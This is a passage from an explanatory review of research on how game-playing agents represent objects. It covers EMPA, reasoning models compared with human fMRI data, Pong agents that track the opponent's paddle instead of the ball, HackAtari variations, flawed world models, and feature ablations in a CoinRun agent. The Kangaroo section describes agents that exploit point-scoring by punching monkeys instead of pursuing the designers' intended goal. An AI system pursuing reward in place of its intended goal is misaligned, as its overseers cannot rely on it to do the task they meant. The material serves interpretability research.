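EMPA has to find the theory θ that best explains the game states *s* it has seen, given its actions *a*. It uses Bayes' rule:

$$p(\theta \mid s, a) \propto p(s \mid \theta, a)\, p(\theta)$$

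The prior p(θ) is the same for every theory, so the best theory is the one that makes the observed states most probable. If the player touches a blue square and it vanishes, theories in which contact destroys or collects blue squares become more probable than theories in which they are walls. EMPA also assumes that all blue squares behave alike, so one touch can be enough to infer how the whole class responds to contact. This matters because a game with only ten classes of object has more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible descriptions.

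To gather evidence, EMPA plans how to bring together objects from classes it hasn't yet seen touch. It then simulates possible futures with its best theory and looks for a sequence of actions that wins the game.

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, with 20 people per game. Every object was a block of a single colour, and the colours varied randomly from player to player, so looks gave no hint of what a thing did. They scored learning efficiency as

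$$\kappa = \frac{w}{n} \times \frac{w}{t}$$

Here *w* is the number of levels the player won, *n* is the number of levels in the game, and *t* is the number of steps the player took. A player who wins all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 0.005. One who wins two of the five in 100,000 steps scores 0.000008, or 1/625 of that score.

EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of the human average on 79 of the 90 games. DDQN (double deep Q-network), a widely used deep RL agent that learns a value for each action, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game modelled on *Zelda*, where the player fetches a key while dodging fast creatures, people and EMPA finished within 500 steps. DDQN took 100,000 steps to win four levels and didn't win the fifth within a million.

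People and EMPA also both took short, direct paths to particular objects. Most of DDQN's contacts were with neutral things such as walls, which are everywhere. It typically touched deadly objects hundreds or thousands of times before learning to avoid them, while people needed only a handful of such contacts.

Tsividis and colleagues say that this isn't a fair comparison. People usually finish these games within 1,000 actions, when DDQN is still acting at random, and DDQN wasn't designed to model human learning. EMPA's success also depends on a close fit between the agent and the test, since the test games are written in the same description language as its theories. Its designers leave open whether the approach would work in a world that the language describes less well.

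A version of EMPA that explored at random instead of planning contacts with objects failed on many games, about as often as DDQN. It still had EMPA's list of objects and rule language, so dividing the screen into the right objects isn't enough for fast learning. The agent also has to seek out those objects and test them.

### Discovering rules in a brain scanner

*The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning* (Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues, 2023) looked for something like EMPA's theories in people's brains. Participants learned games of this kind during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. The study found signs of theories in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Signs of theory updates appeared there too, and also in the fusiform gyrus and the occipital cortex, which handles vision.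 The analysis suggested that information flows from the prefrontal regions to the regions further back during an update.

This is evidence that EMPA's learned rules have something in common with what players' brains do. The comparison with deep RL was less reliable. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar et al., 2026) later reported seven programming errors in the DDQN that Tomov and colleagues had used, including one that restricted its random exploration to two of the six available actions. In the paper's own analysis, EMPA's theories still predicted brain activity better than DDQN did in 19 of 23 brain regions, but both sets of predictions were extremely weak.

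Botos and colleagues then compared the same human players with eight large reasoning models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. The 32 people each played six games, with nine levels per game and 60 seconds per level. Objects were coloured squares with abstract symbols. In *Bait*, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key, and in *Helper*, the player gets food to other characters. Later levels often add new objects or rules, so players have to keep learning.

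The main behavioural measure is *discovery time*, the number of steps a player takes to win a level for the first time. To compare an agent with people, the team took the logarithm of every discovery time and calculated how far apart the two distributions were:

$$D = \int \lvert F_{\text{agent}}(x) - F_{\text{human}}(x) \rvert \, dx$$

F(x) is the share of first wins that had a log step count of at most x. D is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it would equal the logarithm of 10 if an agent needed exactly ten times as many steps as people on every level.

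| Agent | What it received at each step | What it had to start with | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | a separate grid for each type of object | random weights | 3.07 |
| EfficientZero | the same grids | random weights | 3.22 |
| EMPA | a list of objects and positions | a rule language and a game simulator | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | a text list of colours and positions | training on text and reasoning | 0.28 |

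EfficientZero is a deep RL agent that learns a world model and uses it to search ahead. Its distance from people includes the steps it spent on three easier warm-up levels per game. The other reasoning models scored between DeepSeek V4-Pro (0.28) and DeepSeek V4-Flash (0.65), and only V4-Flash was further from people than EMPA.

The reasoning models' weights didn't change during play, so everything they learned about a game was in the text of the conversation, including their own earlier reasoning. DeepSeek V3.2 won 65% of levels with that reasoning and 18% without it. The models also had a prompt with general hints about grid games and how to discover rules.

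In one run of *Zelda*, DeepSeek V3.2 began with more than 12,000 characters of reasoning, mostly about which object it controlled. It chose "up", noticed that the dark blue object had moved from (6,9) to (6,8), and concluded that it controlled that object. Later it died when it touched an object labelled "GOLD", and wrote that the name had suggested treasure. The human association of a colour word had briefly misled it, much as the ice cream misled people in the platform game.

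Discovery time makes some models look better than they are, because it counts only the levels that an agent eventually won. People won 75% of their levels, EMPA 64% and DDQN 28%. The reasoning models ranged from 11% to 65%. Qwen3.5-9B won only 12 of 108 levels, yet its discovery times were much closer to people's than DDQN's were. DeepSeek V4-Pro had the most human-like timing but wasn't among the three reasoning models that won most often. V4-Flash had the least human-like timing of the eight but came second in wins.

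The reasoning models were also less efficient than people at winning a level again. People typically took 32 steps, compared with 34 for EMPA, 40 for EfficientZero and 45 to 88 for the reasoning models. Some Qwen models repeated their whole winning route, including a useless trip to the door before fetching the key. Larger Qwen models did this less, and DeepSeek's models almost never did.

All the artificial players received a scene that somebody had already divided into objects. DDQN and EfficientZero had one grid for each type of object, which Botos and colleagues introduced so that the agents wouldn't have to learn to tell colours apart as well as learn the rules. None of the agents had to find an object's boundary, so the experiment can't show whether any of them would have put it where people do. We therefore can't conclude that the reasoning models learn like people because they divide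 the world as people do.

Both deep RL agents had the object boundaries and still needed far more experience than people, so the boundaries alone aren't enough. EMPA's results without planned exploration are consistent with this. The reasoning models' advantage must come largely from other things they learned before the game began, such as what games are usually like, how to reason about causes and which experiments are worth trying.

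### Predicting players' brain activity

Botos and colleagues also compared the agents' activations with players' brain activity. They left out the largest Qwen model, which was too expensive for them to run themselves. They gave the other seven language models the observations a player had seen, written as text, and recorded each model's activations just before it would have started to reply. The models didn't plan or act here. They then used weighted sums of the activations to predict the brain scanner signal, training on two thirds of the levels and testing on the rest. They separated out the part of the signal they could predict from the game and level, the player's key presses and the passage of time.

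The score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity, averaged over 21 of the players. In the visual regions, the strongest language models scored about 0.07 to 0.10. The best deep RL result, from part of EfficientZero, was below 0.015, and EMPA's theories did no better. The gap was smaller in other parts of the brain, but the language models still scored roughly ten times higher.

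These correlations are small. A value of 0.10 means that the model accounts for about 1% of the variation in the signal. Scanner data are noisy, and nobody knows how high a perfect model could score on these games. Researchers usually estimate that limit by showing people the same thing twice, which is hard to do when players' moves change what they see. In the first level of *Bait*, 14 of 21 players had made a unique sequence of moves by the fifth step. Botos and colleagues point out that language models reach similar correlations when they predict the brain activity of people listening to stories.

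The predictions depend mostly on what is currently on the screen. Shuffling the order of the activations within an episode made them much worse. Giving the model the true rules of the game barely changed them, and cutting its record of earlier observations to a tenth of the full length made them only modestly worse. So the match probably has little to do with the theories players were forming, although Tomov and colleagues had looked for the resemblance to EMPA in those theories.

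Networks trained from scratch have done poorly on this kind of test. Botos and colleagues cite earlier work in which five people played *Super Mario Bros.* in a scanner for about 15 hours each. The researchers trained small networks of the same design to earn reward, to imitate the players' button presses or to reproduce the features of a vision network. The network trained to earn reward predicted brain activity best, but the differences were tiny, and an untrained network came close. Every network's predictions were much worse on two levels that the researchers left out of training. An earlier scanner study of people playing Atari games reported a clearer advantage for an RL agent over a vision network, though it didn't compare the same layers in both.

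An untrained network can do well on *Mario* because it transforms the image consistently. The same few sprites keep appearing, so a random mixture of pixels may be enough to signal a jump or an enemy. To show that training has given a network brain-like representations, researchers therefore need to compare it with an untrained network. The study by Tomov and colleagues did not include this comparison.

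Untrained versions of three Qwen models received the same text as the trained versions but predicted brain activity about as badly as the deep RL agents. The trained versions scored 6.4 to 6.9 times higher. A ready-made list of coloured objects therefore can't explain the result by itself, and something the models learned in training must also contribute.

But training on text may contribute something fairly modest. Nothing makes an untrained language model treat position 6 as closer to position 7 than to position 15. Training teaches it how numbers are ordered, and a model that reads the list correctly can build an accurate map of the screen. A map would help most in visual regions and would depend on the current observation, which fits the results. The deep RL agents started with a map too, but their training favours whatever helps them choose an action, and Botos and colleagues describe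 the agents' activations as compact and focused on action. The agents may therefore have lost much of the layout during training.

One way to test whether a trained language model shares the players' ideas about what the objects are would be to predict the players' brain activity from the objects' positions alone. If a table of coordinates did as well as the model, the model's high scores would show that it had kept track of where the objects were, but would not be evidence that it shared those ideas.

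## What agents trained on Atari games follow

The agents in the coloured-square games received scenes already divided into objects. Agents that play Atari games from the screen get only pixels, so if they represent a ball, they learned to do so during training. Pong is a good game for checking whether they did, because it has only three moving objects, an experimenter can record exactly where each one is, and deep RL agents play it almost perfectly.

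### Ball and paddle positions in a trained network

In *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space*, Cross, Cockburn and colleagues (2021) scanned the brains of six people for four and a half hours each while they played Pong, the driving game Enduro and the shooting game Space Invaders. To compare the players with a deep Q-network (DQN), the agent that DDQN refines, the team fed it the frames the people had seen and recorded the activations of its four hidden layers. The DQN had learned the games without human data.

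For Pong, the researchers labelled each frame by hand with the positions of the two paddles and the position and velocity of the ball. They used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare the distances between frames on these labels with the distances between the same frames in each layer. The correlation was 0.53 for the third layer and 0.55 for the fourth, compared with 0.058 for the raw pixels.

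Pixels do badly on this measure because moving a small ball changes the same number of pixels however far it goes. The network's later layers work more like a map of the game, with similar activations for frames that have the ball and paddles in similar places.

Distances between patterns of the players' brain activity also correlated with distances on the hand-made labels, in all six players and in every region the team examined along the path from vision to movement. In five of the six players, the DQN predicted brain activity better than several control models did. The controls included a DQN trained on a different game and a network trained only to compress the images. They didn't include an untrained network, so we can't tell how much of the match between the DQN and the brain comes from training.

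This is decent evidence that the network represents the layout of the game, but weak evidence that it represents the ball. The labels combine the ball with both paddles, and the opponent's paddle is usually level with the ball, so a network that tracked only the paddles would still match the labels to some degree. RSA couldn't separate the ball from the paddle in the toy Pong agent either.

### Probing for exact positions

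Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, probed for each object separately. An Atari console has 128 bytes of memory, in which the game stores facts such as the ball's height. The team studied the games' code to find which bytes held which facts, which gave them correct labels for 308 quantities in 22 games. They trained a linear probe for each quantity and scored it by F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

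The table gives scores on frames from games played by agents trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common RL algorithm that adjusts the policy directly in small steps.

| Network that the probe reads | Average over 22 games | Pong |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the commonest value) | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Untrained network | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| PPO agent, trained by reward | 0.27 | 0.09 |
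| Network trained to match patches of consecutive frames | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Network trained on the correct labels | 0.78 | 0.87 |

The untrained network beat guessing because random filters still pass on much of the image. It did slightly better on frames from random play, averaging 0.44 overall and scoring 0.17 in Pong. It was worst at small objects such as balls and missiles.

The agents trained by reward did worse than the untrained network in 20 of the 22 games, although PPO agents with this much training averaged 21 in Pong, the maximum score. An agent can therefore play Pong perfectly even when a linear probe finds hardly any exact positions in its last hidden layer.

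Some of the loss is probably a side effect of training rather than a result of the agents discarding what they don't need, since the biggest fall, from 0.68 to 0.07, came in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent never earned any reward. Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary.

The probe results are also compatible with the DQN results. The probes had to predict the exact value out of 256, so a guess one pixel too high counted as wrong. A layer can score well on RSA by getting the distances between frames roughly right. A layer that encodes "the ball is near the top" could therefore do well on RSA and badly on these probes. The two teams also used different training algorithms.

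### An agent with readable decisions

Neither experiment tested what the agents act on. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents whose decisions people can interpret. They named the agents SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents) because all the information must pass through a series of stages made up of concepts people understand.

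1. *Objects.* A program lists the objects in each frame, with their class, size, colour, current position and previous position. In these experiments, the program read the list from the game's memory.
2. *Relations.* Fixed formulas turn the list into quantities such as an object's speed or the vertical distance between two objects.
3. *Action.* A small neural network learns by reward to choose actions from these quantities. The researchers then convert it into a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no questions such as "Is the flag more than 15 pixels to the left?", each of which leads to another question or to an action.
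4. *Pruning.* A person can delete objects, properties, relations or actions that shouldn't matter and train the agent without them.

SCoBots did about as well as ordinary deep RL agents on nine Atari games. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, an unpruned SCoBot averaged 17.2, a PPO agent that played from pixels averaged 16.4, and random play scored −20.7.

The researchers followed the Pong agent's decisions through the tree and found that it compared its own paddle's height with the opponent's. Like the toy agent, it largely ignored the ball. This strategy works because the game's code makes the opponent follow the ball with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the ball's height and the opponent's was 99.6%.

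An agent earns nearly the same reward whether it follows the ball or the opponent's paddle, because both lead to nearly the same actions. The paddle may even be the better cue, because the ball flickers on the screen. Nothing in the game shows the agent that the ball causes the paddle's movement and not the other way round.

### Breaking the link between ball and paddle

To check this reading of the tree, Delfosse and colleagues made a version of Pong called *NoEnemy*, in which the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. The scores of SCoBots and pixel-based PPO agents fell to the level of random play, and the scores of DQN agents dropped similarly. A person could still see the ball and return it.

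The team then removed the opponent from the SCoBot's list of objects and retrained the agent. It averaged 17.5 in ordinary Pong and could also play *NoEnemy*. An agent can therefore win without knowing the opponent's position, and this one did so by returning the ball at steep angles that the opponent struggles to reach. Adding a reward for staying level with the ball also produced agents that didn't rely on the opponent. Pruning the object list could help people who supervise agents, but here someone had to notice the problem first.

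One weakness of *NoEnemy* is that a screen with one paddle is unlike anything the agents saw in training, and a neural network may produce nonsense on unfamiliar input even if it was tracking the ball. *LazyEnemy*, another modified version, mostly avoids this problem. The opponent's paddle stays still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. All three objects look the same as before, and the only difference is that the paddle's height no longer follows the ball's.

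*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, from the same university, reports scores on *LazyEnemy* for several agents and for people who had practised ordinary Pong for less than half an hour. It measures the change in performance relative to random play:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}}) - (M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}})}{\lvert M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}} \rvert}$$

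Here *M* is the player's score and *R* is the score of random play, which is −20.6 in both versions. A change of −100% means that the player has become no better than random. The last column of the table shows the results of the formula for the reported scores.

| Player | Ordinary Pong | *LazyEnemy* | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
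| PPO with object masks | 18 | 12 | −16% |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 | +55% |

DQN and PPO lost most of their advantage over random play, so they evidently relied on the opponent's movement. A score of −15 still means that the agent won about six points for every 21 it lost, so it may have made some use of the ball.

The shortcut isn't inevitable. IMPALA, a deep RL system that learns from many games running in parallel, fell by only three points, which is within the margin of error, though it was a weaker player to begin with. The paper suggests that IMPALA's way of collecting data and updating the policy may help. Its network might help too, but the paper is inconsistent about whether PPO used the same kind. The agent with object masks, which saw the moving objects but not the background, also did fairly well, although it could still see the opponent's paddle.

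### Why saliency maps misled

Before these experiments, saliency maps of PPO and DQN agents playing Pong had highlighted the ball and both paddles. This seemed reassuring, because a good human player would also watch all three.

A saliency map shows which parts of the screen an agent's output is sensitive to, not how the agent uses them. In Pong, an agent could use the opponent's paddle to decide how high to place its own and use the ball only to tell when a shot is coming, and the map would still highlight both. The map also can't show what the agent would do if the ball and the opponent's paddle were at different heights, because in ordinary play they almost never are. The agents' failure in the modified games was the first clear sign that the maps had been misread.

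The problem extends beyond Pong. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) cites a review by Atrey and colleagues, which found that researchers had tested only 7% of the claims they based on saliency maps. It also cites a study by Guo and colleagues in which PPO agents' saliency maps came to resemble human players' gaze patterns. The Pong results suggest that an agent could look at the same places as a person and still choose its moves for different reasons.

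### Attention during training

Beylier and colleagues try to make saliency maps more reliable by measuring them over many frames, following them through training and checking them against behaviour. They call this measurement of the network the agent's *attention* to each object, though the agent needn't have an attention mechanism.

Their method starts from the agent's output and works backwards through the network, dividing the credit for the output among the units in each layer until it reaches the pixels. They then add up the credit for the pixels of each object:

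$$h(o) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \sum_{k} R_k(x)\, R_o^{(k)}(x)$$

In this formula, *N* is the number of frames *x*, and *k* runs over the most important units in the last hidden layer. R_k is the share of the output credited to unit *k*, and R_o^(k) is the share of that unit's credit that goes to object *o*. If one unit has 0.6 of the credit and half of that goes to the ball, while another has 0.4 and a quarter of that goes to the ball, the ball's score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4.

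The team applied this to their own version of Pong. Early in training, the agents attended mostly to the displayed scores. Their attention then moved to the ball, next to the opponent's paddle, and finally to their own paddle, at about the time they began to play better. Attention to the opponent fits the shortcut, but it could also mean that the agent watches the opponent to aim past it.

In another version, the team added a second ball that earned no reward. The agents paid most attention to the rewarded ball but kept attending to the other. The researchers then gave 20 trained agents 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the two balls. The agents mostly chose the ball that had received more attention, but sometimes chose the unrewarded one. When a third version rewarded hitting the second ball, the agents' attention and choices both shifted towards it. Swapping the balls' colours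 didn't change these preferences, so the agents weren't simply choosing a colour.

Early in training, the agents didn't clearly distinguish the two balls or the two paddles, but they distinguished them more as training went on. Infants treat two similar things in different places as two objects from the start, whereas these agents seem to separate things to the extent that doing so helps them earn reward. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers decided in advance which pixels belonged to which object. Their method measures how much an agent's output depends on the ball's pixels, but not whether the agent groups those pixels together.

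The team's best evidence that attention shows what an agent uses comes from Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. By the end of training, DQN placed about 60% of its attention on the bricks, compared with about 20% for PPO. When the researchers changed the bricks' colour, the DQN agents failed almost completely, while the PPO agents played as before. Changing the score display and the wall, which had received little attention, did not affect either type of agent.

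DQN agents don't always depend on the bricks' colour. In the study that tested agents on *LazyEnemy*, a DQN scored 123 in ordinary Breakout and 144 when all the bricks were red. That study used different agents and probably a different change of colour, so it doesn't refute the earlier finding, which may depend on those details.

### Simplified games and human players

*LazyEnemy* belongs to HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 variations on Atari games, made by changing values in a game's memory while it runs. Most are meant to be simpler than the original games. Earlier researchers had tested agents on harder versions, where a lower score might mean only that the game had become more difficult. HackAtari's creators reason that if people do as well or better on a new version, an agent that fails on it had learned the wrong thing.

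*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* tested volunteers on 15 games, with one variation each, to find out whether people do cope with the changes. Each person practised a single game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played its variation for 15 minutes. Of the 160 people who completed the study, 128 remained after the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing or had technical problems. The paper gives 134 in one place without explaining it, but its account of the final dataset gives 128.

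People scored higher on the variation than on the original in 13 of the 15 games. Their scores fell slightly in *Bank Heist*, where the variation adds police cars that chase the player, and more clearly in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where it changes the maze. The agents mostly scored lower on the variations. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the deep RL agents, lost more than half of its advantage over random play on 10 of the 15 games, and the others did worse. The table gives examples, with the score on the original game followed by that on the variation.

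| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Boxing*: the player's boxer is red | −2.8 → −0.9 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| *Breakout*: the paddle and ball are red | 8.4 → 10.3 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| *Freeway*: the cars stand still | 17.7 → 35.8 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| *Kangaroo*: no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| *Space Invaders*: the shields are three pixels to the right | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

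The comparison favors people in two ways. Everyone played the variation last, so some of the improvement may come from practice, and no group played the original game twice to measure that effect. People were also far worse than the agents at most of the original games. In Pong they started only about five points above random play, so their scores had little room to fall. Only eight or nine people played each game, so the results for single games are also quite uncertain.

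These problems probably don't change the main conclusion. Practice might explain a modest gain, but it can't explain why a PPO agent's score drops from 99 to −1 when its boxer changes colour, while people seem unaffected.

### What a drop in score shows

It's less clear what the drops in performance show about how agents represent objects. An agent might fail because it doesn't represent some object, or it might represent the object but have a policy that breaks when something else changes. Some variations separate these explanations better than others.

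*Kangaroo* is the least informative of the games. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys earns more points. Delfosse and colleagues note that agents therefore tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. If the monkeys disappear, such an agent scores zero because it hasn't learned to do anything else. This failure shows that the agent learned a different goal from the one the game's designers intended, but it could still have had an excellent representation of monkeys.

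In *Freeway*, the player steers a chicken across a busy road. An agent that has learned to wait for moving cars to pass might similarly wait forever for a stopped one. It would represent cars well enough to avoid them but be wrong about how they behave.

The colour changes are more informative because the objects still behave exactly as before. In *Boxing*, whatever the agent used to find its own boxer evidently stopped working when the boxer turned red. By the standard set out earlier, an object-like unit should go on tracking a thing when its colour changes, and these agents had no such unit they could use. This doesn't mean that the agent lacked any representation of the boxer in the original game. The agents had only ever seen it in one colour, so training could not have taught them that colour doesn't matter. Infants, by contrast, have had long experience of seeing the same things in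 different light.

*LazyEnemy* comes closest to testing whether an agent uses one particular object, because it keeps every object's appearance and breaks only one correlation. But it can't show that a network doesn't represent the ball. An unpruned SCoBot had the ball's exact position in its input at every step, and its score still collapsed in *NoEnemy* because its policy had learned to use something else. Similarly, a pixel-based agent might have a unit that follows the ball perfectly but give that unit almost no weight.

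Researchers could train a probe to predict the ball's height from a pixel-based agent's network in ordinary Pong, then test it on *LazyEnemy* frames where the opponent's paddle isn't following the ball. If the predictions still tracked the ball, the network would contain information about the ball that its policy doesn't use.

If the network already represents the ball, retraining the last layer on a few games of *LazyEnemy* might be enough to fix the agent. Otherwise, the agent first has to learn to represent the ball.

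### Agents that receive objects

Agents that start from a list of objects do somewhat better. Changes of colour have very little effect on them, because the program that finds the objects has already handled those changes. Of the agents in the HackAtari tests, SCoBots had the smallest overall drop in performance, losing less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games.

When the variation changes how the game works, though, agents with object-based input often fail too. In *Kangaroo*, the score of an agent that received only the outlines of objects fell from 8,425 points to zero. An agent can have the right objects without knowing which of them matter or what the goal is. The results from EMPA and DDQN in the coloured-square games also support this conclusion.

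The SCoBots also had nearly perfect information, which no agent working from a camera would have. Delfosse and colleagues tested whether this mattered by making the program miss 5% of objects and misplace the rest by a few pixels. Agents that used a neural network to choose actions based on this list learned about as well as before in every game except *Kangaroo*, so small errors in finding objects aren't the main difficulty. These tests don't show how well agents do when they have to learn to separate a scene into objects themselves, or when they describe objects only by their position relative to the player.

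### World models that lose the ball

To predict the next few seconds of Pong, an agent has to know where the ball is, how it is moving and what happens when it meets a paddle, so an agent that learns to make such predictions might seem less likely to neglect the ball. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, tested this on five agents that learn a world model and train their policies on its predictions. Four of the five play Pong very well.

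The team froze each agent's world model and used it in place of the game. A separate PPO agent, trained on real Pong, chose the actions, and the world model generated the frames. All five models made obvious mistakes. The team then trained a new policy from scratch inside each frozen model and tested it in the real game. The table gives the scores and one example of each model's mistakes, though most models made more than one kind.

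| Agent | Score of the original agent | Score after training in the frozen model | Example of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | the ball disappears |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | the player's paddle disappears |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | the ball interacts wrongly with a paddle |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | the ball reverses for no reason |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | the paddle responds wrongly to actions |

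Infants a few months old seem to expect objects to move along continuous paths, and a ball or paddle that vanishes breaks this rule. DIAMOND's world model breaks it, yet the agent easily beats the computer's player at Pong. This is compatible with the earlier finding that a probe could read the ball's position from a world model of Breakout, because a model can encode the ball's position in one frame and still predict its next position incorrectly.

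The low scores may exaggerate how bad the models are. A policy that trains inside a faulty model can learn to exploit the faults, for example by relying on a reversal that never happens in the real game. The team also had only one training run of each original agent. But the gap extends beyond Pong. For each of the four systems the team tested, policies trained in the frozen models did worse than the original agents in at least 22 of 26 Atari games.

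The ball's small size is one likely reason for the mistakes. World models usually learn by trying to reproduce the image. If the ball covers 4 of the image's 4,096 pixels, a model that leaves it out can still get 99.9% of the pixels right. Anand and colleagues gave the same explanation for why networks that learn by predicting pixels are bad at representing small objects.

Lu and colleagues tested the idea by adding a second penalty that covers only the ball:

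$$L_{\text{ball}} = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{i \in B} (\hat{x}_i - x_i)^2$$

Here *B* is the set of pixels that belong to the ball, |B| is the number of pixels in it, x_i is the true value of pixel *i*, and x̂_i is the model's prediction. The penalty is zero when the ball is off the screen. Dividing by |B| makes the penalty independent of the ball's size. In the example above, a white ball missing from a black screen adds only about 0.001 to an error averaged over the whole image, but makes this penalty 1.

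The team trained new world models with and without the penalty on the same recorded games, then trained the same kind of policy inside each. The penalty raised the average score in real Pong by 6 to 12 points for four of the five systems. In three of them, the ball also behaved more realistically. STORM didn't improve, probably because its main fault was in how the paddle responded to actions. Even the best policy averaged only −1.0, so the ball was only part of the problem. The method also needs a person to decide that the ball is what matters.

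The original agents play very well despite having such poor models. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because, during normal training, the model only has to be right about situations close to the ones the agent is currently getting into, and new experience from the real game keeps correcting it. In line with this, the models' predictions looked consistent when the agents' own policies chose the actions, but the errors became visible when an outside player took over.

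If constant correction is the explanation, freezing the model partway through training should stop the policy from improving properly. Freezing did this to DreamerV3 and DIAMOND, and to a lesser extent to TWISTER. Simulus didn't get worse, and STORM's results followed no clear pattern, so constant correction can't be the whole explanation.

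## Object detectors in agents trained on CoinRun and mazes

CoinRun and Maze generate a new layout for each episode, which makes it harder for an agent to succeed by memorising a scene than in Pong, where the court always looks the same. Researchers have found internal detectors for particular objects in agents trained on CoinRun and Maze, and have edited them. The edits show whether an agent uses a detector, but even a detector that it uses may group things that a person would treat as different.

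### Features in a CoinRun agent

In CoinRun, the player starts at the left end of a level, jumps over lava and buzzsaws, dodges enemies and collects a coin at the far end, which is the only source of reward. For *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues trained a convolutional network on this game with PPO for about two billion steps. The network receives one 64 × 64 image at a time and has no memory. It outputs action probabilities and a value, which here is roughly the chance of getting the coin.

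The team looked for features in the third of the network's five convolutional layers. This layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers that are high wherever its filter matches the image. For each number, they calculated how much it contributed to the value:

$$\text{contribution}(x) = A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\, d\alpha$$

A(x) is the layer's activations for image *x*, F is the part of the network that turns those activations into a value, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The integral averages the value's sensitivity to each activation as all of them rise together from zero to their actual levels. If the value were the product of two activations, 2 and 3, each would contribute 3, and the contributions would add up to the value, 6.

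The researchers collected these contributions over a few thousand frames and used non-negative matrix factorisation to compress the 32 channels into a few weighted combinations. Most of the combinations were close to single channels. They labelled each combination by looking at the image patches that activated it most.

With four combinations, the labels were "buzzsaw obstacle", "coin", "enemy moving left" and "agent or enemy moving right". A similar analysis with 16 combinations also found walls, the ends of platforms, and the edges and corners of boxes.

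These features only partly match the objects humans see. A person would put an enemy in the same category whichever way it moves, and wouldn't confuse it with their own character. A person would also see a box as one thing, while these features respond to its left edge or its top left corner. The coin feature also responds to a white square in the corner of the screen that shows the player is running right at full speed.

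The network as a whole may still make some of these distinctions. The player is always in the centre of the screen and the speed display is always in the top left, so later layers can use position to distinguish between the things a feature detects. Someone who reads only the feature's label would miss this.

The network sometimes misidentified objects. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin feature, and the value rose from 95% to 98% for one step. In another frame, the network mistook the grey-blue player, crouching against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw, and the value fell from 94% to 85%.

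The agent failed about one level in 200. In one failure, a passing enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the player was in the air, and the player drifted into the buzzsaw. The agent's network has no memory, so it couldn't keep track of the buzzsaw while it was hidden, however good its detector was.

### Removing a feature

Hilton and colleagues tested whether the agent used these features by changing the next layer's weights so that the layer ignored one of the features. This is the same as erasing a probe's direction from the activations. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each version of the agent failed, grouped by what the player hit.

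| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each edit mostly caused the predicted kind of failure, which is strong evidence that the agent uses both features. Removing the left-moving enemy feature also made the agent hit more right-moving enemies, perhaps because enemies can turn around.

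But removing the buzzsaw feature harmed the agent much less than making the buzzsaws invisible did. Repeating the edit never got the agent more than about halfway to complete blindness to buzzsaws without harming its other abilities, so the network must have other ways of detecting them. A supervisor who watched only the labelled feature would miss detections made in these other ways.

The team edited only the features for hazards. They showed that the coin feature contributes to the value, but didn't test whether removing it would change where the agent goes.

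### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues found interpretable features only after training on many different levels. They varied the number of training levels across seven settings and trained two networks at each. Two researchers then judged the eight main features of each network by whether each one consistently picked out the same objects and affected the value in a sensible way. The table shows the results averaged over networks and judges.

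| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on. The network trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level took, and its features picked out irrelevant things in the background.

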